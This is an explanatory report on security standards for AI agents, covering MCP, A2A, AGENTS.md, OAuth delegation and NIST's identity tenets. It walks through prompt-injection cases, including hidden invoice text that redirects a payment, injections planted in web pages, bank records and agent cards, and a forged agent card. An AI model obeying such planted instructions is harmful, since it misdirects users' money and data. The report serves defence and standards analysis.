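# Safety standards for AI agents and who has access to guardrails

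## AI agents, guardrails and the chain from instruction to action

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. If the same model is connected to a mailbox, a browser or a bank account, the system can send email, book flights or transfer money. A guardrail is any technical or procedural control that limits, checks, records or stops what an agent does.

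The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses a working definition: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter criteria to decide which products to catalogue. A system must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely specified tasks. An assistant that can do many errands, such as finding an invoice in a mailbox and paying it, meets these criteria, but a spam filter does not.

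### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." When a task requires an action, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and specifies its inputs, such as a payment tool with an amount and an account number. Other software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then outputs another request or a final answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

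The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, passes on its requests and applies limits. Every action goes through this software, so something other than the model can always block a request before it is carried out. Whether anything does depends on who built the part that handles the request. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. Bolin notes that tools a user adds from outside servers do not run in that sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails. Protection can therefore differ between tools in the same product.

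Guardrails also differ in reliability. A rule in code that blocks payments above $500 produces the same result every time. A classifier, a second model trained to spot suspicious text, catches some attacks and misses others. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first kind deterministic and the second probabilistic, and advises against relying on detection alone.

### Seven links

The path from a person's request to its result divides into seven links. Each offers at least one place for a guardrail.

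| Link | What happens | One possible guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A person states the task | A named payee and a spending limit in the request |
| Planning | The model breaks the task into steps | The person approves the plan before any step runs |
| Reading outside material | The harness passes emails, web pages or files to the model | The harness marks that material as untrusted |
| Tool call | The model requests an operation and the harness runs it | Code checks every request before it runs |
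| Authority | The agent presents a login or other permission to a service | The permission covers one task and then expires |
| Effect on the receiving service | The service moves money or changes a record | The service holds unusual requests for review |
| Record, stopping and redress | People find out what happened, halt the agent and repair the damage | A log that the user can read, with a stop control |

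An agent rarely goes through these steps just once and in order. It reads, calls a tool, reads the result and revises its plan, perhaps many times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the decisive moment because identity, intent, permission and policy all have to come together there. That seems right but incomplete, since a check at that moment can only be as good as the instruction, the agent's reading and the permissions it relies on.

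### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. The invoice looks ordinary to her, but it also contains white text on a white background, which the model receives with the rest of the document. This hidden text is an instruction to send the payment to a different bank account.

This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to remove. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Developers fixed this by putting whatever a visitor types into a slot that the database never executes. A language model has no such slot because it predicts the next piece of text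 from all the text so far, which includes both the woman's request and the plumber's invoice. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

OpenAI holds a similar view. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI is more hopeful than David C about the models themselves, and expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. Even so, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends building systems that limit the harm a successful manipulation can do.

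How much harm an agent can do depends on what it is permitted to do. In computer security, a program that is led to misuse its permissions is called a confused deputy, a term from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*. A company that rented out computer time had given its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write in a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy wrote that the compiler carried authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

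A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate access. The plumber's agent is one because it has the woman's permission to pay, and a stranger uses text to steer how it uses that permission, without needing her password.

Hardy's remedy was to give a program a "capability", a token that both identifies a particular file and authorises its use, so that permission granted for one purpose cannot be used for another. *AgentCap* (2026), a system presented that November, revives the idea for agents by placing a gate outside the model that evaluates each proposed call, including where its contents came from. Checking calls one at a time can still miss harmful combinations. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with permission to read confidential documents and to send email can leak the documents by combining the two, without breaking either rule.

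The invoice is invented but plausible. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes nearly the same attack on a company's invoice processing. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found two live campaigns that plant hidden instructions for agents in web pages. In a controlled test, the security firm Blue41 sent a bank customer two euro cents with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request to log in again. No money moved, and Blue41 sells this kind of testing, but the test shows that a bank's own records can carry hostile text.

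### The invoice at each link

The woman controls her instruction. If she says "Pay the plumber's invoice", the agent uses whatever account number it finds, whereas "Pay Harris Plumbing no more than $300, to the account I used in March" gives the harness details to check the payment against. According to The Decoder, OpenAI similarly advises users to give explicit instructions rather than an open-ended order to go through the mail and do whatever it requires. But she can't specify the account this way if she has never paid this plumber, because the account number is what she wants the agent to look up.

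The model developer and the harness maker are both responsible for planning. The developer trains the model, and the harness maker decides whether the user sees the plan. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that shows the user the whole plan for approval before anything happens. A harness can go further and lock the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that fix their list of tool calls before they read any outside material. Hidden text then cannot add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox to a stranger, but it can still change the content of a planned step. In the paper's example, an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss, and text planted in the calendar can change the message but not who receives it. Paying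 an invoice is harder to protect, because the account number comes from the untrusted document itself. If the plan is to find the invoice, read the account number and pay it, the money can go to a thief even when the user approves the plan and the agent follows it.

To protect the agent when it reads the invoice, the harness maker can wrap the text in tags that mark it as outside material, and the model developer can train the model to disregard instructions within such tags. Both measures lower the odds of a successful attack without ruling it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design in which a second model, which has no tools, reads the document and can return only an answer of a fixed form, such as a number. This would keep hidden instructions from reaching the model that can pay, but it would not stop a false account number, which has the same form as a true one.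 Software that discards text no human could see would catch this invoice, but it would miss one with the false number printed in plain view, which can also deceive people.

Next the model requests the payment, and the harness either runs it at once or stops to ask, as its maker decided in advance. *A2AS* suggests human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank accounts. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked. How well approval protects the user depends largely on what the question shows. "Pay $240 to Harris Plumbing?" encourages her to approve, while a warning that she has never paid this account and that its number came from invisible text would probably stop her. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts users click through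 create an illusion of oversight.

She can grant the agent only the forms of authority that her bank or payment service offers. If the agent uses her ordinary login, it can do whatever she can do, often for as long as the session lasts. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, which here would be payments to saved payees, up to a set sum, for one day. The transfer to the thief would then fail even if the hidden text had completely misled the model. This limit is less convenient because she would have to add a new plumber's account herself, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

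The request then reaches the bank, which controls only the sixth link. The bank could compare the plumber's name with the name on the account, or delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account. Neither check requires it to know anything about AI, but it would help to know that an agent was making the request. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, observe that an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared with it, and so looks like the user to the other side. The bank would also need to know the user's instructions to refuse a request for exceeding them.

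If the payment still goes through, she has to notice it, stop any further payments and try to get the money back. The harness maker's software may log what the model read and requested, and the bank records the transfer. She needs both records to show that hidden text, not her request, caused the transfer. Whether she recovers the money depends on the bank and payments law, and possibly on whether her permission to the agent counts as authorising the transfer.

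### What different standards settle

A standard is a published specification or set of requirements that many parties agree to follow, either voluntarily or because they have to. Such documents serve very different purposes.

A connection protocol sets a shared format so that separate systems can exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic began in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google began in 2025, connects agents to one another. Genasci Smith and colleagues stress that such protocols let agents connect but do not govern what happens afterwards. For example, a payment request can be correctly formatted whether it contains the plumber's account number or the thief's.

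A technical safety requirement states what a system must do or withstand. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems in TS 104 223, and David C aligns his advice on prompt injection with that document. Such a requirement could oblige payment agents to confirm every new payee, but the bank could not tell whether an agent had done so unless the two also shared a message format for the confirmation.

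Management-system standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, covers how an organisation assesses its information security risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its controls. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure under agents. A harness maker could hold the certificate and still sell a product that pays unfamiliar accounts without asking for confirmation. A household has no management system to certify.

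Law can compel, penalise and assign losses, but ordering someone to refund the woman does not create evidence of who caused the loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that courts and regulators currently lack a record tying an agent's harmful action to the responsible party. They also argue that the EU's AI Act leaves gaps because it sorts systems by intended use in listed contexts, while an agent with access to a person's whole digital life can do damage outside all of them.

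### Two claims to test

The first claim is that no single standard makes an agent safe along the whole chain. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that research treats credentials, access control, prompt injection and audit trails in isolation. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably let a person trace each consequential action to whoever asked for it, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds that agents lack a standard mechanism for authorising each action before it runs. Both works propose their own designs to fill the gap, which is a reason for some caution, and only the texts of the standards can confirm what they cover. The lack of a single standard also matters less if several standards together cover the chain, since few technologies rely on only one. The more serious possibility is that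 the standards do not work together, so that, for example, a limit set by the user is never passed on to the bank.

The second claim is that guardrails are concentrated in large organisations. A company that deploys agents can assign staff to sandboxes, access limits, monitoring and logs, while the woman with the invoice has only the settings that her product and her bank offer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) finds that developers often delegate security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks, and calls for ready-made protections such as prebuilt sandboxes. But individuals already have some guardrails, including approval prompts and plan review, and a bank that checks payees protects households as well as firms. The comparison should be narrower, covering who can set a limit that the agent cannot exceed, read the log, halt the agent midway and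 recover the loss.

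## What the protocols for connecting agents cover

Developers who connect an agent to a mailbox or a payment service usually follow a published specification, so these specifications are useful for testing the claim that no single standard covers the whole chain. They include MCP, A2A and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A both use a convention from internet engineering in which MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY or OPTIONAL leaves the choice open. The MCP maintainers specify in their overview that these words have this force only in capitals. But the same page has a lower-case "must" in the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", so by the maintainers' definition, the rule that would protect a user most directly is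 not a formal requirement. The maintainers acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommend that developers build consent and access controls into their own applications.

### MCP from connection to result

The current version of MCP, named 2026-07-28 after its release date, replaced the version of November 25, 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own computer or over the internet. The woman with the plumber's invoice might have an agent that reaches her mailbox through one MCP server and her payment service through another.

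The harness, which *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls the "host", first connects to servers by creating a separate connector, called a client, for each one. Earlier versions of the protocol began with a handshake and could keep a session open. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) records that the maintainers removed both, so every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's features. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy, handling consent and keeping servers apart, so that the mailbox server cannot read the whole conversation or see what goes to the payment service. This separation exists only if the maker of the harness builds it.

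Installing a server on one's own computer carries a further risk, because with "one-click" installation a client can run embedded commands without showing them to the user. A Model Context Protocol proposal on local servers warned that the specification at the time did not address this kind of installation.

Next, the client asks each server for its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The payment server might list a tool for sending money that takes an amount and an account number. Because the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use, a hostile server can plant instructions in them. Servers can also attach annotations, which are hints about a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data or can delete it. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that clients MUST treat annotations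 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it gives developers no test for deciding which servers to trust. A server that later changes its list SHOULD notify clients that have asked for such notices, but the page doesn't require the host to ask the user again about a tool whose description has changed.

When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. Servers MUST validate inputs, implement "proper access controls", limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. The measures that involve the user are only recommendations. The client SHOULD ask her to confirm sensitive operations, show her the inputs before sending them, and log the call. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse. A harness that pays $240 without asking can therefore still conform to MCP if its developer had a good reason to leave out the confirmation step.

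The July version gives the payment server a better way to request input. Instead of acting, the server can return a question. The host gets an answer, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase describes using this to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. A payment service could hold a first transfer to an unfamiliar account in the same way. This is close to the shared confirmation format that the invoice example lacked. But in the specification's sample exchange, the reply contains only "accept" and the answer, with no proof that a person supplied either.

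The server then returns a result, which the harness adds to the text the model reads. If the server has published a schema for its results, they MUST match it and the client SHOULD check that they do, but a false account number in the right format would still pass. The duty to sanitise outputs might help with the invisible text in the invoice, but *Tools* does not define a sanitised output. It is hard to see what a full definition would be for email, since a mailbox server that removed every sentence resembling an instruction would not be much use.

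### Authorisation and records

*Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorisation OPTIONAL. Servers on the internet that support it SHOULD follow a procedure built on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application access to an account at another without sharing their password. The client makes a request, the server refuses it and points to an authorisation server, and the user's browser opens so that they can approve access. The authorisation server then issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request. Servers on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT follow this procedure. They take credentials from their environment, in practice keys or passwords already stored there.

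Within the procedure, a server MUST check that each token was issued specifically for it, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other. This blocks one kind of confused deputy, in which a server takes a token meant for one service and uses it at another. It does not help with the plumber's invoice, where the token is genuine and the payment server is the right one.

MCP recommends but does not require least privilege, which means that a client requests only the scopes (named permissions, such as reading files) it needs. If the server does not specify which scopes a request requires, the client requests all the scopes the server lists as supported, a list that is supposed to be minimal. When a later operation needs more, the client adds the new scopes to its earlier ones, so by default an agent's permissions grow over the course of a task. A payment service could define a scope that covers only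 saved payees, but MCP does not require it to.

MCP also does little to record what happened. The July version deprecates its own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. It also documents how to attach trace identifiers to requests so that people can match logs from different systems. These identifiers could help the woman show what caused the transfer, if both companies adopt them and give her the logs. MCP supports cancelling a request, but cancelling does not return money already transferred.

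The phrase "cannot enforce" describes a real limit, because a payment server has no access to the woman's screen and cannot detect whether her harness asked for consent. Yet the maintainers impose other duties that a server cannot observe, such as the rule that clients MUST keep certain tokens confidential. They could have written MUST for confirmation of sensitive operations too, which would have put a harness that skipped the question in breach even if no message revealed it. One plausible reason for the softer wording is that many agents run with nobody present. A draft extension for file transfers, described on the Model Context Protocol blog in November 2026, has the host get the user's approval before it sends a file, and lets "agent policy" decide when there is no user to ask.

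### A2A and AGENTS.md

Some errands involve a second agent. For example, the woman's agent might ask a plumbing company's agent to correct the invoice. A2A supplies the format for that exchange, and its first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's introduction to A2A 1.0 explains the protocol through four objects. An agent card describes an agent, its abilities, its address and how to authenticate to it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry the parts of the conversation, and an artifact is the task's output.

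A2A is stricter than MCP about access. The 2025 text of the A2A Protocol requires a server to authenticate every incoming request against the requirements on its own card, but does not cover how the client gets its credentials. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (AGNTCY, 2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents. A caller that asks for a list of tasks receives only those it is allowed to see, and a server must check access before it cancels a task or reveals that the task exists.

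An agent can sign its card so that others can verify where it came from. If a card is unsigned, an attacker can copy it and change only the address, which redirects work meant for the original agent. An attacker can also hide a prompt injection in a card's description. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can cooperate without needing to share their plans, their internal reasoning or how their tools work. Companies that do business with competitors have good reason to want this. But a user who approves her own agent's plan then knows little about what a second agent will do to carry out its part.

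AGENTS.md, which came from OpenAI, is much simpler. *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* (It's FOSS) describes it as a Markdown file (lightly formatted text) that gives coding agents consistent guidance about a project. A team might write there which tests to run, or that the agent must never touch the customer database. The model reads the file along with the rest of its input, so such a rule is a probabilistic guardrail. If the model misreads the rule, nothing stops it from touching the database unless the harness also blocks access. The file can also do harm, because someone who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's instructions to the agent.

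### Who decides what the specifications require

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts all three formats. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open-source projects, set it up in December 2025 with MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI and goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. By October, the foundation hosted ten projects, including OpenSandbox, a platform from Alibaba for running agents in isolation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

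This arrangement is meant to ensure neutrality. The foundation argues in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) that a project whose supporters include direct competitors holds together only if no single participant controls it. Membership is open to organisations, usually for a fee. At launch, It's FOSS listed fees of $200,000 for Gold members and $10,000 for Silver members, with a free tier for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies. By August 2026 the foundation had 247 members.

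Paying a fee does not by itself change a specification. Anyone can bring an idea for MCP to a working group, and a working group or the core maintainers can sponsor a formal proposal. The core maintainers help decide which proposals go into a release. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created the protocol, was still a lead maintainer in October 2026, so Anthropic has kept some influence under neutral hosting. Less public detail is available about how the maintainers of A2A and AGENTS.md decide on changes.

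From 2027, the MCP maintainers plan to release new versions every March and September, with the next due on March 30. They stop accepting new features two and a half months before each release. In the last month, they accept only critical security fixes and repairs of serious defects, which need a full vote of the core maintainers. A new safety requirement that misses the deadline waits another six months. Recommendations can become requirements over time, however. Under the July text, authorisation servers SHOULD identify themselves in their responses so that clients don't confuse one server with another, and the maintainers expect to make this a MUST in a future version.

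### How real MCP servers are configured

Implementations can differ from a protocol's text, however well it is drafted. A harness maker may ask for confirmation at every step even though MCP only recommends it, and a server operator may ignore a requirement marked MUST. Old versions also stay in use after a new one appears. Researchers therefore have to examine running systems to learn what happens in practice, and several did so in 2026.

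*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55 per cent exposed tools without any authentication. The study also examined the 119 OAuth servers it was able to test, by inspecting traffic and sending probes. It found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaws, present on 96.6 per cent of those servers, concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself automatically. The MCP maintainers deprecated that mechanism two months later, though it still works for the sake of compatibility.

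Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, ran four rounds of scans in July 2026. More than 21,000 server instances were detectable on the public internet. Padilla confirmed 640 as production servers, tested 414 of them while they were running, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tool instances had no access controls and could run shell commands, which can do almost anything on the machine. This appears to conflict with the rule that servers MUST implement proper access controls. Between scans, 41.6 per cent of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Padilla takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but many short-lived experiments could also explain it.

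A third count looks much milder. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a September census, reports that one in nine scanned servers exposed an unauthenticated surface and that about 7.6 per cent had a high-severity problem after correction.

The figures of 91.8, 40.55 and about 11 per cent measure different things, and the three projects drew on different populations. A server without OAuth may still require a password or key, so Padilla's figure is an upper bound on missing authentication among the servers tested. An open server is also not always a mistake. The standard example in MCP's documentation is a tool that returns the weather, and a public weather service hardly needs a login. A better measure would be the share of servers that let anyone change records or reach private data. The 687 shell tools come closest to it, and they are bad enough that the dispute over percentages doesn't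 matter much.

The September census traces the serious problems more to "fail-open defaults" (settings that let callers in unless someone changes them) than to sophisticated attacks. A company can pay someone to change the defaults, but a person who installs a server at home will probably keep them. MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists its main readers as developers, server operators and security professionals.

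All of these scans reach only servers on the public internet, so they miss those on people's own computers and inside company networks. They also do not test the harness, where most of MCP's recommendations about consent apply. Even if a study found every server secure, it would not show whether the woman was asked before her money moved. Scans for missing logins also reveal little about prompt injection. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* report (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), from an industry group, puts the failure to separate input from instructions in a different category from missing authentication and missing access control.

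### Complementary layers or a common connector

People who work on these protocols tend to defend the gaps as a division of labour. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a stack in which each project has its own layer: AGENTS.md holds instructions, goose runs the agent, MCP connects it to tools, A2A connects it to other agents, and agentgateway manages routing, policy and monitoring at the boundary. The Linux Foundation (2026) likewise calls A2A "complementary" to MCP. On this view, faulting MCP for not governing payments is like faulting the web's basic protocol for not checking whether a shop is honest.

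Some technical features support this view. Since July, MCP requests sent over the web must include the method and the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a payment tool without reading the rest of the message. Without a common format, someone would have to write that control separately for every product. Guardrails built by other people can also use the trace identifiers and the mid-call question.

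Critics answer that the protocol gives developers a place to attach guardrails but doesn't supply the guardrails themselves. The security company Akamai, which sells protection of this kind, reviewed the July version shortly before its release. It credited the maintainers with eliminating session hijacking, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods, but concluded that the redesign leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries. The MCP maintainers make a similar point in a March 2026 post on tool annotations. They write that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and not on any one server. The post quotes a reader's suggestion that tools carry labels showing whether they read private data, are exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, and that the harness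 block the combination of all three after reading untrusted material. Such labels would help only if servers applied them honestly and the harness acted on them.

Setting the three formats against the seven links shows where each view holds.

| Link | MCP | A2A | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | No standard field for the user's limits | A message states the task for the other agent | Written guidance for a project |
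| Planning | Left to the host | Hidden by design | Guidance the model may or may not follow |
| Reading outside material | Servers must sanitise results; clients should check them | Cards may carry injections | The file is itself material the agent reads |
| Tool call | Common format; user confirmation recommended | Left to each agent | Can list commands to use or avoid |
| Authority | Optional, with strict token rules once adopted | Servers must check every request | None |
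| Effect on the receiving service | The server may ask a question before acting | The task returns a status and a product | None |
| Record, stopping and redress | Logging recommended; cancellation; no redress | Task history; cancellation; no redress | None |

The stack argument works best for the middle of the chain, where the protocols have distinct jobs and fit together reasonably well, but it works badly at the ends. The woman can tell her agent to pay no more than $300 to the account she used in March, but an ordinary MCP call carries only the tool's name, its arguments and some technical details about the client. Unless the payment service has designed its own input for such a limit, her instruction never reaches that service, which is the only party that could reliably refuse the transfer. Google and PayPal are adding a separate protocol for payment authorisation on top of A2A, which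 suggests that the developers closest to the problem do not expect the connection layer to solve it.

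## What the standards for agent identity and delegated authority cover

Identity standards establish who is acting, and standards for delegated authority establish what one party may do on another's behalf. If an AI agent logs in to a payment service with a customer's password and requests a $240 payment to a plumber, the service can't tell whether the customer or the agent sent the request, or whether the customer limited what the agent may spend. Engineers wrote most of the standards now in use for phone apps and company servers, before today's AI agents existed, and several standards bodies are adapting them.

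### Delegation with OAuth

With OAuth, on which MCP builds its optional authorisation, the woman would give her agent access to the payment service, and later withdraw it, as follows:

1. The harness sends her browser to the payment service's authorisation server, along with its own identifier and the scopes it wants, such as permission to create payments.
2. She logs in on the payment service's own page, so the harness never handles her password, and approves or refuses the scopes.
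3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the harness trades for an access token. The harness may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens later without asking her again.
4. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that its scopes cover the request.
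5. If she withdraws her permission, the refresh token stops working, and the agent loses access once its last access token expires.

The service can now identify which application is calling and for which customer, and she can cut the agent off without changing her password. It still cannot determine whether she or the model chose this payment. Scopes are also coarse. A scope for creating payments covers a payment of $24 or $24,000. Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek, interviewed in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, points out that access for a single task is hard to define precisely, so the grant is often broader than the task.

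An extension called Rich Authorization Requests addresses this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's core standards, published it in 2023. Instead of a label, the harness sends a structured description, such as permission to pay up to $300 to one named account. The woman sees those details on the approval page, and the payment service can refuse a $340 payment whatever the model has read. Her limit therefore has a standard place in the authorisation step, though not in the tool call. But each service defines its own fields for these descriptions and has to build the checks that enforce them, so a given service may not offer the option.

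Access tokens can also be stolen. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends short-lived tokens and a technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the program signs each request with a private key it does not share. A thief who copies only the token then cannot use it.

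### Shared logins and chains of agents

Many people skip these steps and give the agent their password. NIST says this is common with both personal and company accounts, and objects that it destroys accountability because nobody can later distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account has much the same effect.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes that an agent working for one person should have its own identity. Each request should also carry the identity of the person who asked, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If a woman may pay anyone up to $5,000 a day and her agent may pay saved payees up to $300, the agent can pay only saved payees, up to $300, and the log shows both names.

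A company can set this up for its own staff because it runs the directory that issues the identities. NIST acknowledges that a shop or bank has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), is in the early stages of exploring authenticators that would tie an agent to its user. According to the post, consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also easy to use.

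Identity gets harder to track when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the woman's agent asks a bookkeeping agent to settle the invoice, and the bookkeeping agent calls the payment service. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, explains that the last service in the chain often receives only the credential of the agent that called it. The woman's intent and her $300 limit are lost unless someone has built the system to pass them along.

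OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, is a partial remedy. The bookkeeping agent presents the token it received along with proof of its own identity. The authorisation server can then issue a new token that identifies the woman as the person being served and the bookkeeping agent as the current actor. The token can also list earlier actors, but the standard forbids services from basing access decisions on them. The authorisation server also decides whether the new token grants less access than the old one.

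If the woman's agent gives two helpers a copy each of her $300 spending permission, they can spend $600 between them. To keep her total at $300, the agent has to split the permission, say into $200 and $100, or have both helpers count their spending against one shared limit. Security engineers use the term attenuation for the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes down a chain. The IETF is developing Transaction Tokens, which preserve the original request and its context as it moves from program to program, but their design assumes that the programs are in one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems. The woman, the bookkeeping firm and the payment service do not share such a domain. WorkOS, which sells login software, considers deep delegation chains an unsolved problem and warns companies that depend on them to expect to do pioneering work.

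### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST writes technical guidance that is voluntary for most organisations but influential well beyond the US government. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples from commercial products. In February 2026 the centre asked for advice on a possible project about agents in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper listed existing standards the project might use, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE (a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs). The centre also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, how an agent might convey the intent of an action, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation.

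The centre received around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. More respondents favoured extending existing standards than designing new ones. Companies gave NIST similar answers in a separate consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus in that consultation that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

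On October 27, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they demand:

- Every agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
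- People come in when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

Separating permission from decision is the most direct response to prompt injection, because a limit enforced outside the model holds even when hidden text misleads the model. The tenets therefore call for deterministic access decisions. Biometric Update notes that stopping a confused deputy requires combining the tenets on delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. It also quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST seems to mean controls on the model's behaviour, since access limits are also guardrails in the broad sense.

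NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and says the project aims to close that gap. The August post suggests that the gaps are in identities for consumers' agents and authority that remains valid through a long chain of delegation, both still in development. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens are already available. The tenets are design goals, so a product maker cannot be certified against them, and a bank cannot reject a request for breaching them. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example systems. In the meantime, the NCCoE is accepting comments on a rolling basis through its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI).

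The scope has widened since February. Booth and colleagues had planned to focus on enterprises, where organisations have more control over agents and the systems they reach, and to exclude agents from untrusted outside sources at first. They mentioned individuals' agents only as a later possibility. After reading the responses, the centre decided to include consumer uses, and the tenets apply to both enterprise and consumer uses. This counts somewhat against the claim that protection is built only for organisations, although demonstrations in either setting are still to come.

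### Signed requests and signed payments

Websites have traditionally identified visiting programs by a line of text that the program supplies, which anyone can copy. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets the sender prove where a web request came from. The sender chooses which parts of the request to protect, such as the address and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the contents, and signs them with a private key. The receiver looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. If someone changes $240 to $2,400 in transit, the check fails only if the sender included the digest in the signature.

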